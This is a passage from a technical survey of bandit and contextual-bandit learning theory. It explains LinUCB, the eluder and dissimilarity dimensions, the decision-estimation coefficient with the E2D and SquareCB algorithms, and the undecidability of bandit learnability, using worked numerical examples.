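The optimistic learner takes the action with the highest reward under any model in $\mathcal{F}_t$. As in the proof for UCB, its loss in a round is at most the *width* at the chosen action, which is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards that models in $\mathcal{F}_t$ predict for it. The guarantee above covers only past actions, not the next one, so the regret is small only if models that agree on the past actions must also agree on the next.

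### LinUCB

Linear models have this property. Suppose that each action a has d known features, forming a vector $\phi(a)$ of length at most 1, and that its mean reward is $\langle\theta, \phi(a)\rangle$ for an unknown vector $\theta$. The LinUCB algorithm estimates $\theta$ by least squares and takes the action with the largest value of

$$\langle \hat\theta_t, \phi(a) \rangle + c\,\sqrt{\phi(a)^{\top} V_t^{-1} \phi(a)}, \qquad V_t = I + \sum_{i<t} \phi(a_i)\phi(a_i)^{\top}.$$

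The second term is a bonus for directions in which the learner has little data. Suppose there are two features, and the learner has taken an action with features (1, 0) 99 times. That action's bonus is now 0.1c, while an action with features (0, 1) still has the full bonus of c. An action with features (0.71, 0.71) has a bonus of 0.71c, because the learner has never taken it but has learned something about it from the first action.

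The regret proof tracks the determinant of $V_t$, which starts at 1 and grows by a factor of $1 + u_t$ in round $t$, where $c\sqrt{u_t}$ is the bonus at the chosen action. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so after $T$ rounds the determinant is at most $(1 + T/d)^d$. Since $u_t$ is at most $2\ln(1+u_t)$, the $u_t$ sum to at most $2d\ln(1+T/d)$, and the bonuses sum to at most $c\sqrt{2dT\ln(1+T/d)}$. If $\theta$ can be any vector of length at most 1, $c$ has to be of order $\sqrt{d\ln T}$, and the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms.

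This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. With ten features, a million actions and 10,000 rounds, $d\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while $\sqrt{AT}$ is 100,000, which is ten times the maximum possible regret. LinUCB also matches the optimal rate given earlier for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors.

### The eluder dimension

Extending this argument to other classes requires a substitute for the number of features. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) proposed one and explained it with a politician who is hiding her position from reporters. Everything she tells them must be new, meaning it can't follow from what she has already said. The eluder dimension measures how long she can keep this up.

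Formally, fix a true model $f^*$ and a scale $\varepsilon$. Consider sequences of actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ such that for every i there is a model $f_i$ in the class with

$$|f_i(a_i) - f^*(a_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j<i} (f_i(a_j) - f^*(a_j))^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The model $f_i$ is nearly right about all the earlier actions and clearly wrong about $a_i$. A learner who has tried only the earlier actions may therefore still believe $f_i$, and $a_i$ can surprise it. The *eluder dimension* $d_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest such sequence, for the worst $f^*$ in the class and the worst scale no smaller than $\varepsilon$. (Russo and Van Roy's original version compares any two models with each other instead of comparing each with $f^*$, which can make the dimension larger.)

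Suppose one of four headlines has a reward of 1, the other three have a reward of 1/2, and the scale is 0.4. Suppose also that headline 4 is the one with the reward of 1.

- Headline 1 can surprise the learner, because it would pay 1 if it were the good one.
- After headline 1 has paid 1/2, headline 2 can still surprise the learner. The model in which headline 2 is good is right about headline 1 and wrong about headline 2.
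- Headline 3 can surprise the learner for the same reason.
- Headline 4 can't, because after three failures only the true model is left.

This sequence has length 3. No other order gives a longer one, because each surprise rules out at least one wrong model and there are only three. With A headlines, the eluder dimension is A − 1, while the VC dimension of the corresponding yes-or-no class is 1.

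Now suppose a shop sells tea, coffee and a box with both, and the profit on the box is the sum of the other two. Once the learner knows the exact profits on tea and coffee, it can work out the profit on the box, so the longest sequence has length 2. In this exact case, independence means ordinary linear independence. Allowing small errors makes sequences somewhat longer. For example, a model that is off by $0.7\varepsilon$ on both tea and coffee passes the test on past actions but is off by $1.4\varepsilon$ on the box.

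### From the dimension to a regret bound

The next step is to count the rounds in which the width is large. Let $d$ be the eluder dimension at scale $\alpha$, and suppose some surviving model is wrong by more than $\alpha$ about the reward of the learner's current action. Suppose also that the past rounds are divided into disjoint groups. If accurate predictions on a group would have determined the current action's reward to within $\alpha$, the wrong model's total squared error on that group must exceed $\alpha^2$. Its total squared error over all past rounds is at most $4\beta^2$, so at most $4\beta^2/\alpha^2$ groups can meet this condition.

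Now suppose the width exceeds $\alpha$ in N rounds. We put each action from these rounds into a group whose earlier members don't settle its reward. By the definition of the dimension, each group has at most d members. With about N/d groups, there must eventually be an action whose reward is settled by every group. So N/d can't be much more than $4\beta^2/\alpha^2$, and N is at most about $(4\beta^2/\alpha^2 + 1)\,d$.

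It follows that the nth largest width is at most of order $\beta\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding these up over T rounds gives order $\beta\sqrt{dT}$, and substituting for $\beta$ gives

$$R(T) = O\Big(\sqrt{d_E(\mathcal{F}, 1/\sqrt{T}) \cdot \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta) \cdot T}\,\Big).$$

The bound grows with $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ because the learner must rule out models that fit by luck, and with the eluder dimension because it must try enough different actions. For an infinite class, the number of models needed to approximate every member closely replaces $|\mathcal{F}|$. For linear models, the logarithm of that number and the eluder dimension are both $d$ up to logarithmic factors, so the formula matches LinUCB's rate of $d\sqrt{T}$.

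Russo and Van Roy proved a bound of the same form for the regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the prior. This is useful because posterior sampling doesn't need to find the most optimistic model, which can be very hard to compute in a complicated class.

### How large the dimension is

The table gives the eluder dimension for several classes, leaving out constants for the linear and generalized linear ones.

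| Class | Eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Finitely many actions or models | At most the smaller of $A$ and $\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert - 1$ |
| Linear in d features | $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Generalized linear, with slopes between $\mu$ and $L$ | At most $(L/\mu)^2\, d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Parity of a hidden subset of d switches | At most $d$ |
| One neuron with d inputs | At least $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ |

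A generalized linear model passes a linear score through a fixed increasing curve. Websites often model click rates this way, using an S-shaped logistic curve. If scores stay between −1 and 1, $(L/\mu)^2$ is only 1.6. But a click rate of 0.7% corresponds to a score of −5, where the curve is nearly flat, and $(L/\mu)^2$ rises to about 1,400. This multiplies the regret bound by 38.

Bakhtiari (2026) proved in *Eluder dimension* that the dimension of such a class must grow as the curve gets flatter. The regret need not grow as much. If the definition of the dimension considers only models close to the optimal one, the large factor moves into a term that matters less as T grows.

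The eluder dimension can be small even when a generalized linear model would need many features to represent the class. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the parity class. For example, a machine with 30 switches might return 1 if an even number of switches in a hidden subset are on, and −1 otherwise. The class of possible reward functions has eluder dimension at most 30, but a generalized linear model would need at least 32,767 features to represent it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists another family, kernel methods, which fit functions using a measure of similarity between inputs. For these, the eluder dimension is equivalent to *information gain*, an older measure of how much observations can reveal about the function.

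Neural networks can have much larger eluder dimensions. A single ReLU neuron, which computes a linear function and replaces negative values with zero, is the earlier example of a class that is easy to fit but hard to explore. Li and colleagues consider neurons whose output is positive only in a small cap around one point of a sphere. In high dimensions, a sphere contains a huge number of points that lie outside each other's caps. If the true reward is zero everywhere, trying one point gives the learner no information about the neurons centred on the others, so each point can surprise the learner in turn. With 30 inputs, the eluder dimension at scale 0.1 is at least 30 billion.

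Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved an exponential lower bound on the eluder dimension. They also showed that any algorithm can need exponentially many trials to find the best action for a network with one hidden layer, even without noise, so for some neural networks a better analysis would not remove the difficulty.

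In other cases, the eluder dimension is large even though the problem is trivial. Suppose a drug has n dose levels and works at every dose above some unknown cutoff, and we ignore side effects. Li and colleagues give the eluder dimension of this class of cutoffs as n. Yet the highest dose is best whatever the cutoff, so a learner who always prescribes it has no regret.

### Actions that inform but don't pay

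Optimism itself can also be the problem. Foster and Rakhlin describe a class in which a few low-reward actions reveal the best action. There are $2^{20}$ ordinary actions (about a million), numbered in binary. One of them has reward 1 and the rest have reward 1/2. There are also 20 informative actions, one for each binary digit of the best action's number. An informative action has reward −1 if its digit is 1 and reward 0 if its digit is 0.

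Without noise, a learner can try each informative action once, read off the number and play the good action from then on, with a total regret of at most 40. An optimistic learner never tries the informative actions, because under every model they give a reward of at most 0 and ordinary actions give at least 1/2. It searches through the ordinary actions instead and incurs a regret of about 262,000 on average before it finds the good one. Posterior sampling fails in the same way, since an informative action is not best under any model.

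The eluder dimension also does not account for the shortcut. It is the length of the longest sequence of surprises, and that sequence leaves out the informative actions. Adding these actions makes the problem thousands of times easier, but the dimension stays at $2^{20} - 1$.

The example is contrived, but informative actions that earn no reward are common. A diagnostic test costs money and cures nobody, yet it can be the best first step. Optimism can also fail without such planted actions. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards equal to the cube of a linear score, with noise. At first nearly every action has a score close to zero, and cubing makes it too small to detect through the noise. The best possible learner first spends about $d^3$ rounds finding an action with a reasonable score, and then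 treats the problem as roughly linear. Its regret is of order $d^3 + d\sqrt{T}$. With 100 features, the search adds about a million to the regret and dominates it for the first 100 million rounds. The paper proves that UCB is suboptimal for problems of this kind.

### Too much exploration with contexts

In problems with contexts, optimism can have the opposite fault. In another example from Foster and Rakhlin, the learner chooses between a safe action and a risky one for each of N types of visitor. Under the true model, the safe action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the risky one always gives 0. The class also contains N false models, one for each type of visitor. Each matches the true model except on its own type, where the risky action gives 1 and the safe one gives 0.

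When a new type of visitor arrives, no data contradicts the false model for that type, so the optimistic learner takes the risky action and loses 1/2. This happens with every new type, so if a million types arrive one after another, the learner loses 500,000. An algorithm based on prediction instead of optimism, the subject of the next section, has regret of order $\sqrt{AT\ln|\mathcal{F}|}$, which is about 5,300 here.

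Dong and colleagues found a similar problem with neural networks. If the class contains two-layer networks, an optimistic learner can need exponentially many trials even when the true reward is linear, because some network in the class always predicts a high reward for an untested action. Their algorithm does not use optimism and seeks only a local maximum, an action that small changes can't improve much. This makes the task feasible, but a local maximum may be far worse than the best action.

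The eluder dimension is still relevant to contextual problems. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* cites lower bounds that involve it for contextual learners that aim for instance-dependent regret, which is much lower on easy problems.

### The dissimilarity dimension

The eluder dimension counts surprises about any action, including actions that no sensible learner would keep taking. Brukhim, Dudik and colleagues, in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023), proposed a measure that concentrates on good actions. Their *dissimilarity dimension* is the largest d for which there are d pairs of a model and an action, $(f_1, a_1), \dots, (f_d, a_d)$, such that

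$$f_i(a_i) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for all } i, \qquad |f_j(a_i) - c| \le \varepsilon/\sqrt{d} \quad \text{for all } i<j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward the learner is aiming for and c is some value no greater than $\alpha - \varepsilon$. Each action is good under its own model, and all the later models give it nearly the same, clearly lower reward.

The dissimilarity dimension is never more than nine times the eluder dimension (at a slightly smaller scale), and it can be far smaller. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class in which the actions are points on a circle. The reward is linear near the best action, but on a semicircle away from it the models can take small positive or negative values at any N points. The eluder dimension is at least N, because the learner can mispredict the reward at each of those points, while the dissimilarity dimension is at most 16 for every N. The usual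 analysis would therefore give an arbitrarily large regret bound for optimistic least squares, although the algorithm's regret doesn't depend on N.

For linear rewards with n features, the dissimilarity dimension is at most 4n + 3, without the eluder dimension's factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. But the regret bound is $1 + 12\,d^{1.25}\sqrt{CT}$, where d is the dissimilarity dimension and C is at least $\ln(2T)$. This is weaker than the eluder bound, which grows only with the square root of its dimension. With a dimension of 16 and rewards between −1 and 1, the new bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about half a million rounds have passed. Brukhim and colleagues leave open whether the power of 1.25 can be reduced.

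The dissimilarity dimension is still exponential for ReLU neurons, and it doesn't reflect the benefit of informative actions. In the example with $2^{20}$ ordinary actions, each model has its own good action, and every other model gives that action a reward of exactly 1/2. The dimension is therefore at least $2^{20}$, with or without the 20 actions that reveal the answer.

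## From prediction to decisions: the decision-estimation coefficient

In the example with a safe and a risky action, the optimistic learner loses because it acts on the most favourable model the data allow, even if that model is implausible. A learner can instead act on ordinary predictions and randomize enough to correct the wrong ones. A regression method predicts the reward of each action without accounting for exploration, and a separate rule turns these predictions into probabilities of taking each action.

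### What the regression method has to guarantee

In round t, the regression method uses the past data to produce a function $\hat f_t$ that predicts the reward of any action in any context. If $f^*$ is the true mean reward and $p_t$ is the learner's distribution over actions, the *estimation error* over T rounds is

$$\mathrm{Est} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_t}\big[(\hat f_t(x_t,a) - f^*(x_t,a))^2\big].$$

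Est weights the prediction error for each action by the probability that the learner takes it, so a wrong prediction about an action the learner never takes adds nothing. The estimation method has to predict before it sees the outcome, and the contexts can arrive in any order. Exponential weights can do this, with each model as an expert. Foster and Rakhlin show that Est then stays of order $\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 10, regardless of the number of rounds.

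The simplest way to use the predictions is epsilon-greedy, which has regret of order $(A\,\mathrm{Est})^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With $A = 10$ actions, $T = 10^6$ rounds and $\mathrm{Est} = 10$, that is about 46,000.

### SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB algorithm, from 2020, explores an action less the worse it looks. Each round has four steps:

1. The regression method predicts the reward of each action in the current context.
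2. Let b be the action with the highest prediction. Every other action a gets probability $1/(A + \gamma(\hat f(b) - \hat f(a)))$.
3. Action b gets the remaining probability.
4. The learner draws an action, observes its reward and passes the result to the regression method.

The rule in steps 2 and 3 is *inverse gap weighting*, which Naoki Abe and Philip Long introduced in 1999 for linear rewards. Suppose the predictions for three headlines are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and $\gamma = 20$. The second headline gets probability $1/(3 + 20 \times 0.1) = 0.20$ and the third gets $1/(3 + 20 \times 0.4) \approx 0.09$, which leaves about 0.71 for the first. With $\gamma = 200$ the first would get about 0.94, and with $\gamma = 0$ each headline would get $1/3$.

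In their later analysis, Foster and Rakhlin use a slightly different version, $1/(\lambda + 2\gamma \times \text{gap})$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any predictions $\hat f$ and any true rewards $f^*$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f^*(a^*) - f^*(a)] \;\le\; \frac{A}{\gamma} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(\hat f(a) - f^*(a))^2\big],$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best action. The original version satisfies the same inequality with slightly larger constants.

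The dangerous case is when the best action has a low predicted reward. If its predicted gap is g, the learner takes it with probability roughly $1/(\gamma g)$. The prediction is wrong by about g, so this action contributes about $g^2/(\gamma g) = g/\gamma$ to the expected squared error. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives g, which is about what the learner loses by preferring another action. If the learner gave the action a much smaller probability, it could keep losing g per round without collecting the data needed to correct the prediction.

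Adding the inequality up over T rounds gives

$$R(T) \le \frac{AT}{\gamma} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est},$$

and $\gamma = \sqrt{AT/\mathrm{Est}}$ makes the two terms equal, for a total of $2\sqrt{AT\,\mathrm{Est}}$. For a finite class this is of order $\sqrt{AT\ln|\mathcal{F}|}$. With the same ten actions and million rounds as above, $\sqrt{AT\,\mathrm{Est}}$ is 10,000, less than a quarter of the epsilon-greedy figure (ignoring constants in both).

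SquareCB also handles the example with the safe and risky actions. For a new type of visitor, only one of a million models predicts a reward for the risky action, so the average prediction is close to 0 for the risky action and 1/2 for the safe one. With $\gamma$ set as above, at about 380, the learner takes the risky action in about one round in 190. Over a million new types, it loses about 2,600, while the optimistic learner loses 500,000.

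Foster and Rakhlin report that SquareCB is part of Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source library behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer service, and of Meta's Pearl library. They also cite documented deployments of SquareCB or its weighting rule at Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel company Expedia. These deployments are evidence that the method is practical, but they provide little evidence about the regret bound, because a company can't observe what the best policy would have earned.

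### A game between the learner and nature

The A in SquareCB's bound comes from treating the actions as unrelated. When there are too many actions for that, the exploration rule has to depend on the model class. Foster and colleagues define the best rule as the learner's strategy in a game against nature, and the value of this game is the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC):

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M}, \hat M) = \min_{p}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[\,f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

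Here $\hat M$ is the learner's current guess about the environment. The learner picks a distribution p over decisions, where a decision $\pi$ can be a single action or a whole policy. Nature then picks the true model M from the class.

- $f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi)$ is the learner's regret under M, where $f^M$ is the mean reward and $\pi_M$ is the best decision.
- $D_H^2(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi))$ is the squared Hellinger distance between what the learner would observe under M and what the guess predicts. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities P and Q, it is the sum of $(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q})^2$ over the outcomes, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common.
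- $\gamma$ is the price nature pays for each unit of this distance.

For click rates of 8% and 5%, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0037, so telling them apart takes a few hundred visitors (on the order of 1/0.0037). In bandit problems where the learner estimates only mean rewards, the squared difference in means can replace the squared Hellinger distance.

Nature chooses a model to make the learner's decisions bad, but it is penalized if those decisions would show that the guess is wrong. A small DEC means that the learner can choose its decisions so that any large regret comes with evidence against the guess. When no guess is specified, $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M})$ is the value for the worst guess. A guess can be a mixture of models, because exponential weights produces such mixtures.

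### Estimation-to-Decisions

The *Estimation-to-Decisions* algorithm (E2D) plays this game in every round:

1. An estimation method turns the data so far into a guess $\hat M_t$.
2. The learner computes the distribution $p_t$ that solves the game for this guess.
3. It draws a decision from $p_t$, observes the result and adds it to the data.

The true model is one of nature's options, so the regret in round t is at most the DEC plus $\gamma$ times the squared distance between the guess and the truth in that round. Summing over rounds gives

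$$R(T) \le \mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M})\cdot T + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est},$$

where Est is now the total squared Hellinger distance. Bayes' rule keeps it small. From the earlier $\ln N$ bound for logarithmic loss, Foster and Rakhlin derive that Est is at most $\ln|\mathcal{M}| + 2\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The table gives the DEC for several problems and the regret that follows from the best choice of $\gamma$. It omits logarithmic factors, and it omits constants except in the first DEC value.

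| Problem | DEC | Regret of E2D |
|---|---|---|
| A unrelated actions, bandit feedback | $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$ | $\sqrt{AT\,\mathrm{Est}}$ |
| Any number of actions, full feedback | $1/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Est}}$ |
| Linear rewards, d features | $d/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{dT\,\mathrm{Est}}$ |
| A ordinary actions, $\log_2 A$ informative ones | $\log_2 A/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{T\log_2 A\,\mathrm{Est}}$ |
| Concave rewards, d dimensions | $d^4/\gamma$ | $d^2\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Est}}$ |
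| Smooth (Lipschitz) rewards, d dimensions | $\gamma^{-1/(d+1)}$ | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}\,\mathrm{Est}^{1/(d+2)}$ |

For unrelated actions, inverse gap weighting is the exact solution of the game, so SquareCB is E2D applied separately in each context. Under this weighting, nature's payoff is the same whichever action it makes the best.

For linear rewards, the solution combines gap weighting with an *optimal design*, a distribution over actions under which a linear model's squared error at any single action is at most d times its average squared error. Exploring with this distribution therefore reveals any large prediction error, even if there are millions of actions.

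The DEC is never much larger than the eluder dimension divided by $\gamma$ (for a version of the dimension that compares pairs of models), and it can be far smaller. For example, if the reward is 1 minus the output of a ReLU neuron, the eluder dimension grows exponentially with the number of inputs $d$, but the DEC grows only like $d^4$ because the reward is concave. If the sign of the ReLU term is reversed, the reward is again the small cap on a sphere, and the DEC is large enough to give the exponential lower bound of Foster and colleagues.

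Solving the game exactly can be hard for a complicated class, but the learner can instead use any distribution with a proven bound on nature's payoff. That bound then replaces the DEC in the regret guarantee. All the upper bounds in the table can be read this way.

### The informative actions again

In the example with $2^{20}$ ordinary actions and 20 informative ones, Foster and Rakhlin bound the DEC with a simple strategy. With probability $\varepsilon = 40/\gamma$, the learner takes a random informative action, and otherwise it takes the action that would be best if its guess were correct.

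If nature's model has the same best action as the guess, the learner loses only when it explores, and at most 2 each time, so its expected loss is at most $80/\gamma$. If the best actions differ, they differ in at least one of their 20 binary digits. The learner tests that digit with probability $\varepsilon/20$, and the prediction is then wrong by 1, so the expected penalty for prediction error is at least $\gamma\varepsilon/20 = 2$. No decision can lose more than 2, so the expected loss minus this penalty is at most zero.

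Over a million rounds, E2D's regret bound is about 17,000, ignoring constants, while the optimistic learner loses about 262,000. The bound is still far above the 40 that a learner loses by reading off the digits. A refinement of E2D removes most of this difference, reducing the regret to roughly the number of digits.

### Lower bounds and the constrained version

The DEC also limits what any other algorithm can achieve. Up to logarithmic factors, Foster and colleagues prove that the minimax regret lies between

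$$\max_{\gamma}\,\min\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M})\,T,\;\gamma\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\gamma}\,\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M})\,T,\;\gamma\,\mathrm{Est}\}.$$

The lower bound uses a restricted DEC, which excludes models whose best reward is much higher than the guess's. For $A$ unrelated actions, the lower bound is largest when $AT/\gamma = \gamma$, which gives the correct rate of $\sqrt{AT}$. The bound is also tight for Lipschitz rewards. For linear rewards, it gives only $\sqrt{dT}$, while the optimal regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

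In 2023, Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han sharpened the theory by replacing the price $\gamma$ with a hard limit. In the *constrained DEC*, nature can choose only models that are hard to distinguish from the guess:

$$\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal{M},\hat M) = \min_p \max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi)] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[D_H^2(M(\pi),\hat M(\pi))\big] \le \varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

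After T rounds, a learner can't reliably distinguish models at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The constrained DEC at this radius is therefore a loss per round that it can't avoid. In the version Foster and Rakhlin prove, for rewards between 0 and 1, every algorithm has regret per round of at least

$$\tfrac18\Big(\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal{M}) - 6\varepsilon - \tfrac1T\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{24\sqrt T},$$

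in some environment of the class. The matching upper bound is $\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal{M})\,T$, up to logarithms and an extra term of $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal{M}|}$, but at the larger radius $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{M}|/T}$. It requires that the DEC not fall too abruptly as the radius shrinks.

The hard limit can improve the bound a great deal. Suppose one of $T^2$ actions is good, and a special action earns nothing but reveals the good one with probability $1/\sqrt{T}$ each time it is tried. Over a million rounds, a learner needs about 1,000 tries of the special action, so its regret is of order 1,000. The constrained DEC gives this rate up to logarithmic factors. The original bound is at least of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 30,000, for every $\gamma$. Foster and Rakhlin still prefer the original for designing algorithms, because its game is easier to solve and the two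 versions behave similarly on most of the classes they study.

### The cost of estimation

The remaining gap between the bounds comes from $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$, which accounts for the error in estimating the model. This term appears only in the upper bound, and neither bound is tight for every class.

Suppose a learner has 10,000 rounds to choose among ten unrelated actions with unknown mean rewards. A class that approximates every possible list of ten means needs $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ of about 10, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound is then of order $\sqrt{10 \times 10{,}000} \approx 316$, and the upper bound is of order 1,000. Both bounds are the same for linear rewards with ten features, but the optimal regret is of order 316 for the unrelated actions and 1,000 for the linear rewards. This is because a learner with unrelated actions can find the best one without estimating the whole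 model accurately, whereas a learner with linear rewards incurs regret from estimating all ten coefficients.

Both errors occur in ridge bandits. In the earlier example with the cube of a linear score, the optimal regret is of order $d^3 + d\sqrt{T}$. An action in a random direction has an average squared reward of about $15/d^3$, so the lower bound implies that the learner needs about $d^3$ rounds to find a promising direction. The upper bound requires more evidence by a factor of $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$, which is about $d$, so it is uninformative until about $d^4$ rounds have passed. With 100 features, the lower bound gives a search time of about a million rounds, which is correct, while the upper bound gives about 100 million. After the search, the problem is roughly linear, and the lower bound is too small, at $\sqrt{dT}$ instead of $d\sqrt{T}$.

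Better analysis of E2D may not be enough to close this gap, because Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that algorithms that learn about the reward only through a regression method are suboptimal for ridge bandits. Separating prediction from exploration makes these algorithms general, but it also keeps them from being optimal here.

### The information ratio

The analysis of posterior sampling bounded the expected regret in a round by $\sqrt{A \times \text{information gained}}$. The *information ratio*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, generalizes the factor A. It is the squared expected regret in a round divided by the information that the round provides about which action is best. If this ratio is at most $\Psi$ and the learner gains information I, then

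$$\text{regret} - \gamma I \;\le\; \sqrt{\Psi I} - \gamma I \;\le\; \frac{\Psi}{4\gamma},$$

which has the same form as the DEC of a bandit.

By the minimax theorem, the DEC game usually has the same value if nature moves first by announcing a prior over the models. The learner then faces a Bayesian problem, and Foster and Rakhlin note that the information ratio always bounds the value of this game. For A actions, posterior sampling achieves $A/(4\gamma)$, close to the optimal $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$.

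This makes Bayesian arguments useful even for a learner without a prior, and the bound for concave rewards in the table comes from such an argument. But the minimax theorem proves only that a good distribution over decisions exists, and does not give a way to compute it.

### Adversarial environments

So far the true model has stayed fixed. An adversary that can switch models can also pick one at random in each round, which looks to the learner like a fixed environment that is a mixture of models. The learner therefore has to do well against every mixture, including those outside the original class. Foster, Rakhlin, Ayush Sekhari and Karthik Sridharan showed in 2022 that the DEC of the *convex hull*, the set of all such mixtures, governs regret in the adversarial problem. Their upper bound replaces $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

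For unrelated actions with arbitrary reward distributions, a mixture of two models is already in the class, so the DEC doesn't change. This is consistent with Exp3 having essentially the same worst-case regret as the best stochastic algorithms.

Mixtures make the problem with informative actions much harder. Suppose that in each round the adversary tosses a coin to choose between two good actions that differ in every binary digit. Each informative action then shows a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, whichever pair the adversary has picked, so the informative actions don't help the learner identify the pair. The two good actions still earn 3/4 on average while the other ordinary actions earn 1/2, and the learner has to search through about a million actions to find them.

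### Offline regression

E2D needs a prediction method that updates in every round and predicts well on whatever sequence of data the learner generates. Standard regression software has a weaker guarantee, which covers only a batch of independent examples from one distribution. That guarantee can be enough if the contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. David Simchi-Levi and Yunzong Xu showed this for SquareCB with a small number of actions, and *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extended the result to large action sets.

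Their algorithm, OE2D, divides the run into epochs. At the start of each epoch after the first, it fits a reward function $\hat f$ to the data from the previous epoch and keeps it until the epoch ends. In each context, it chooses the distribution p over actions that solves

$$\min_p\,\max_{a}\;\Big\{\hat f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{b\sim p}[\hat f(b)] + \frac1\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(p,a)\Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(p,a) = \max_{g,g'\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{(g(a)-g'(a))^2}{\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{b\sim p}[(g(b)-g'(b))^2]}.$$

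The first two terms are the predicted loss from choosing p instead of a. The *coverage* term is large if two models can differ on a while matching on the actions that are likely under p. The value of this problem, for the worst $\hat f$ in the class, is the *decision-offline estimation coefficient* (DOEC). Unlike the DEC, it doesn't involve the error of the current estimate, which an offline method can't control round by round.

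For A unrelated actions, the coverage of action a is at most $1/p(a)$, and using this bound in the game gives inverse gap weighting again. The DOEC is at most $A/\gamma$ in this case and at most $d/\gamma$ for linear rewards. The resulting regret bounds match those of E2D up to logarithmic factors. With epochs that double in length, the algorithm needs about 20 regression fits in a million rounds. If the horizon is known, a different schedule needs only about five. Qin and Zhang also allow an adversary to corrupt the rewards in up to C rounds, which replaces $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ in the bound with $C + \ln|\mathcal{F}|$. With 1,000 models, 100 corrupted rounds would raise the bound by a factor of about four.

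Qin and Zhang prove that any distribution with a small DOEC also has a small DEC, up to minor terms, but a small DEC may not guarantee an equally small DOEC. For a version of the informative-actions problem with k digits, they bound the DOEC by order $\sqrt{k/\gamma} + k/\gamma$. This gives a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, whereas E2D achieves $\sqrt{T}$. They leave open whether the DOEC, like the DEC, implies a lower bound on regret.

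## Whether any single measure decides what can be learned

Bounds based on the DEC sometimes leave open whether a problem is learnable. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, without noise. A learner has essentially no chance of finding the good action, so its worst-case regret is close to T. But Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, point out that for this class the original DEC gives an infinite upper bound on regret and a lower bound below 1. In supervised learning, by contrast, a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

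A class of bandit reward functions is *learnable* if, for every tolerance α, some algorithm finds an action whose reward is within α of the best after a fixed number of rounds, with high probability, whichever function in the class is the true one. Hanneke and Yang prove that, without noise, these are exactly the classes with a no-regret algorithm, although the fastest way to find a good action can incur a lot of regret. Every class with finitely many actions is learnable, so learnability is only in question when the action set is infinite.

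In classification with bandit feedback, the learner predicts a label and finds out only whether it was right. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023) proves that such a problem is learnable exactly when a variant of the Littlestone dimension is finite, even with infinitely many labels. This gave some reason to hope for a counterpart of the VC dimension in interactive learning.

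### A class whose learnability is undecidable

Hanneke and Yang explicitly define a single class of noise-free reward functions whose learnability is *independent* of the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), meaning that the axioms imply neither that the class is learnable nor that it isn't. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) distinguishes independence from another sense of "undecidable", in which no algorithm can determine, from the description of any given class in a family, whether that class is learnable.

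The construction starts from a problem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2019. A learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution over numbers and must pick a finite set of numbers whose probability is nearly the highest possible. Whether any learner can do this depends on how large the set of real numbers is, which ZFC leaves open.

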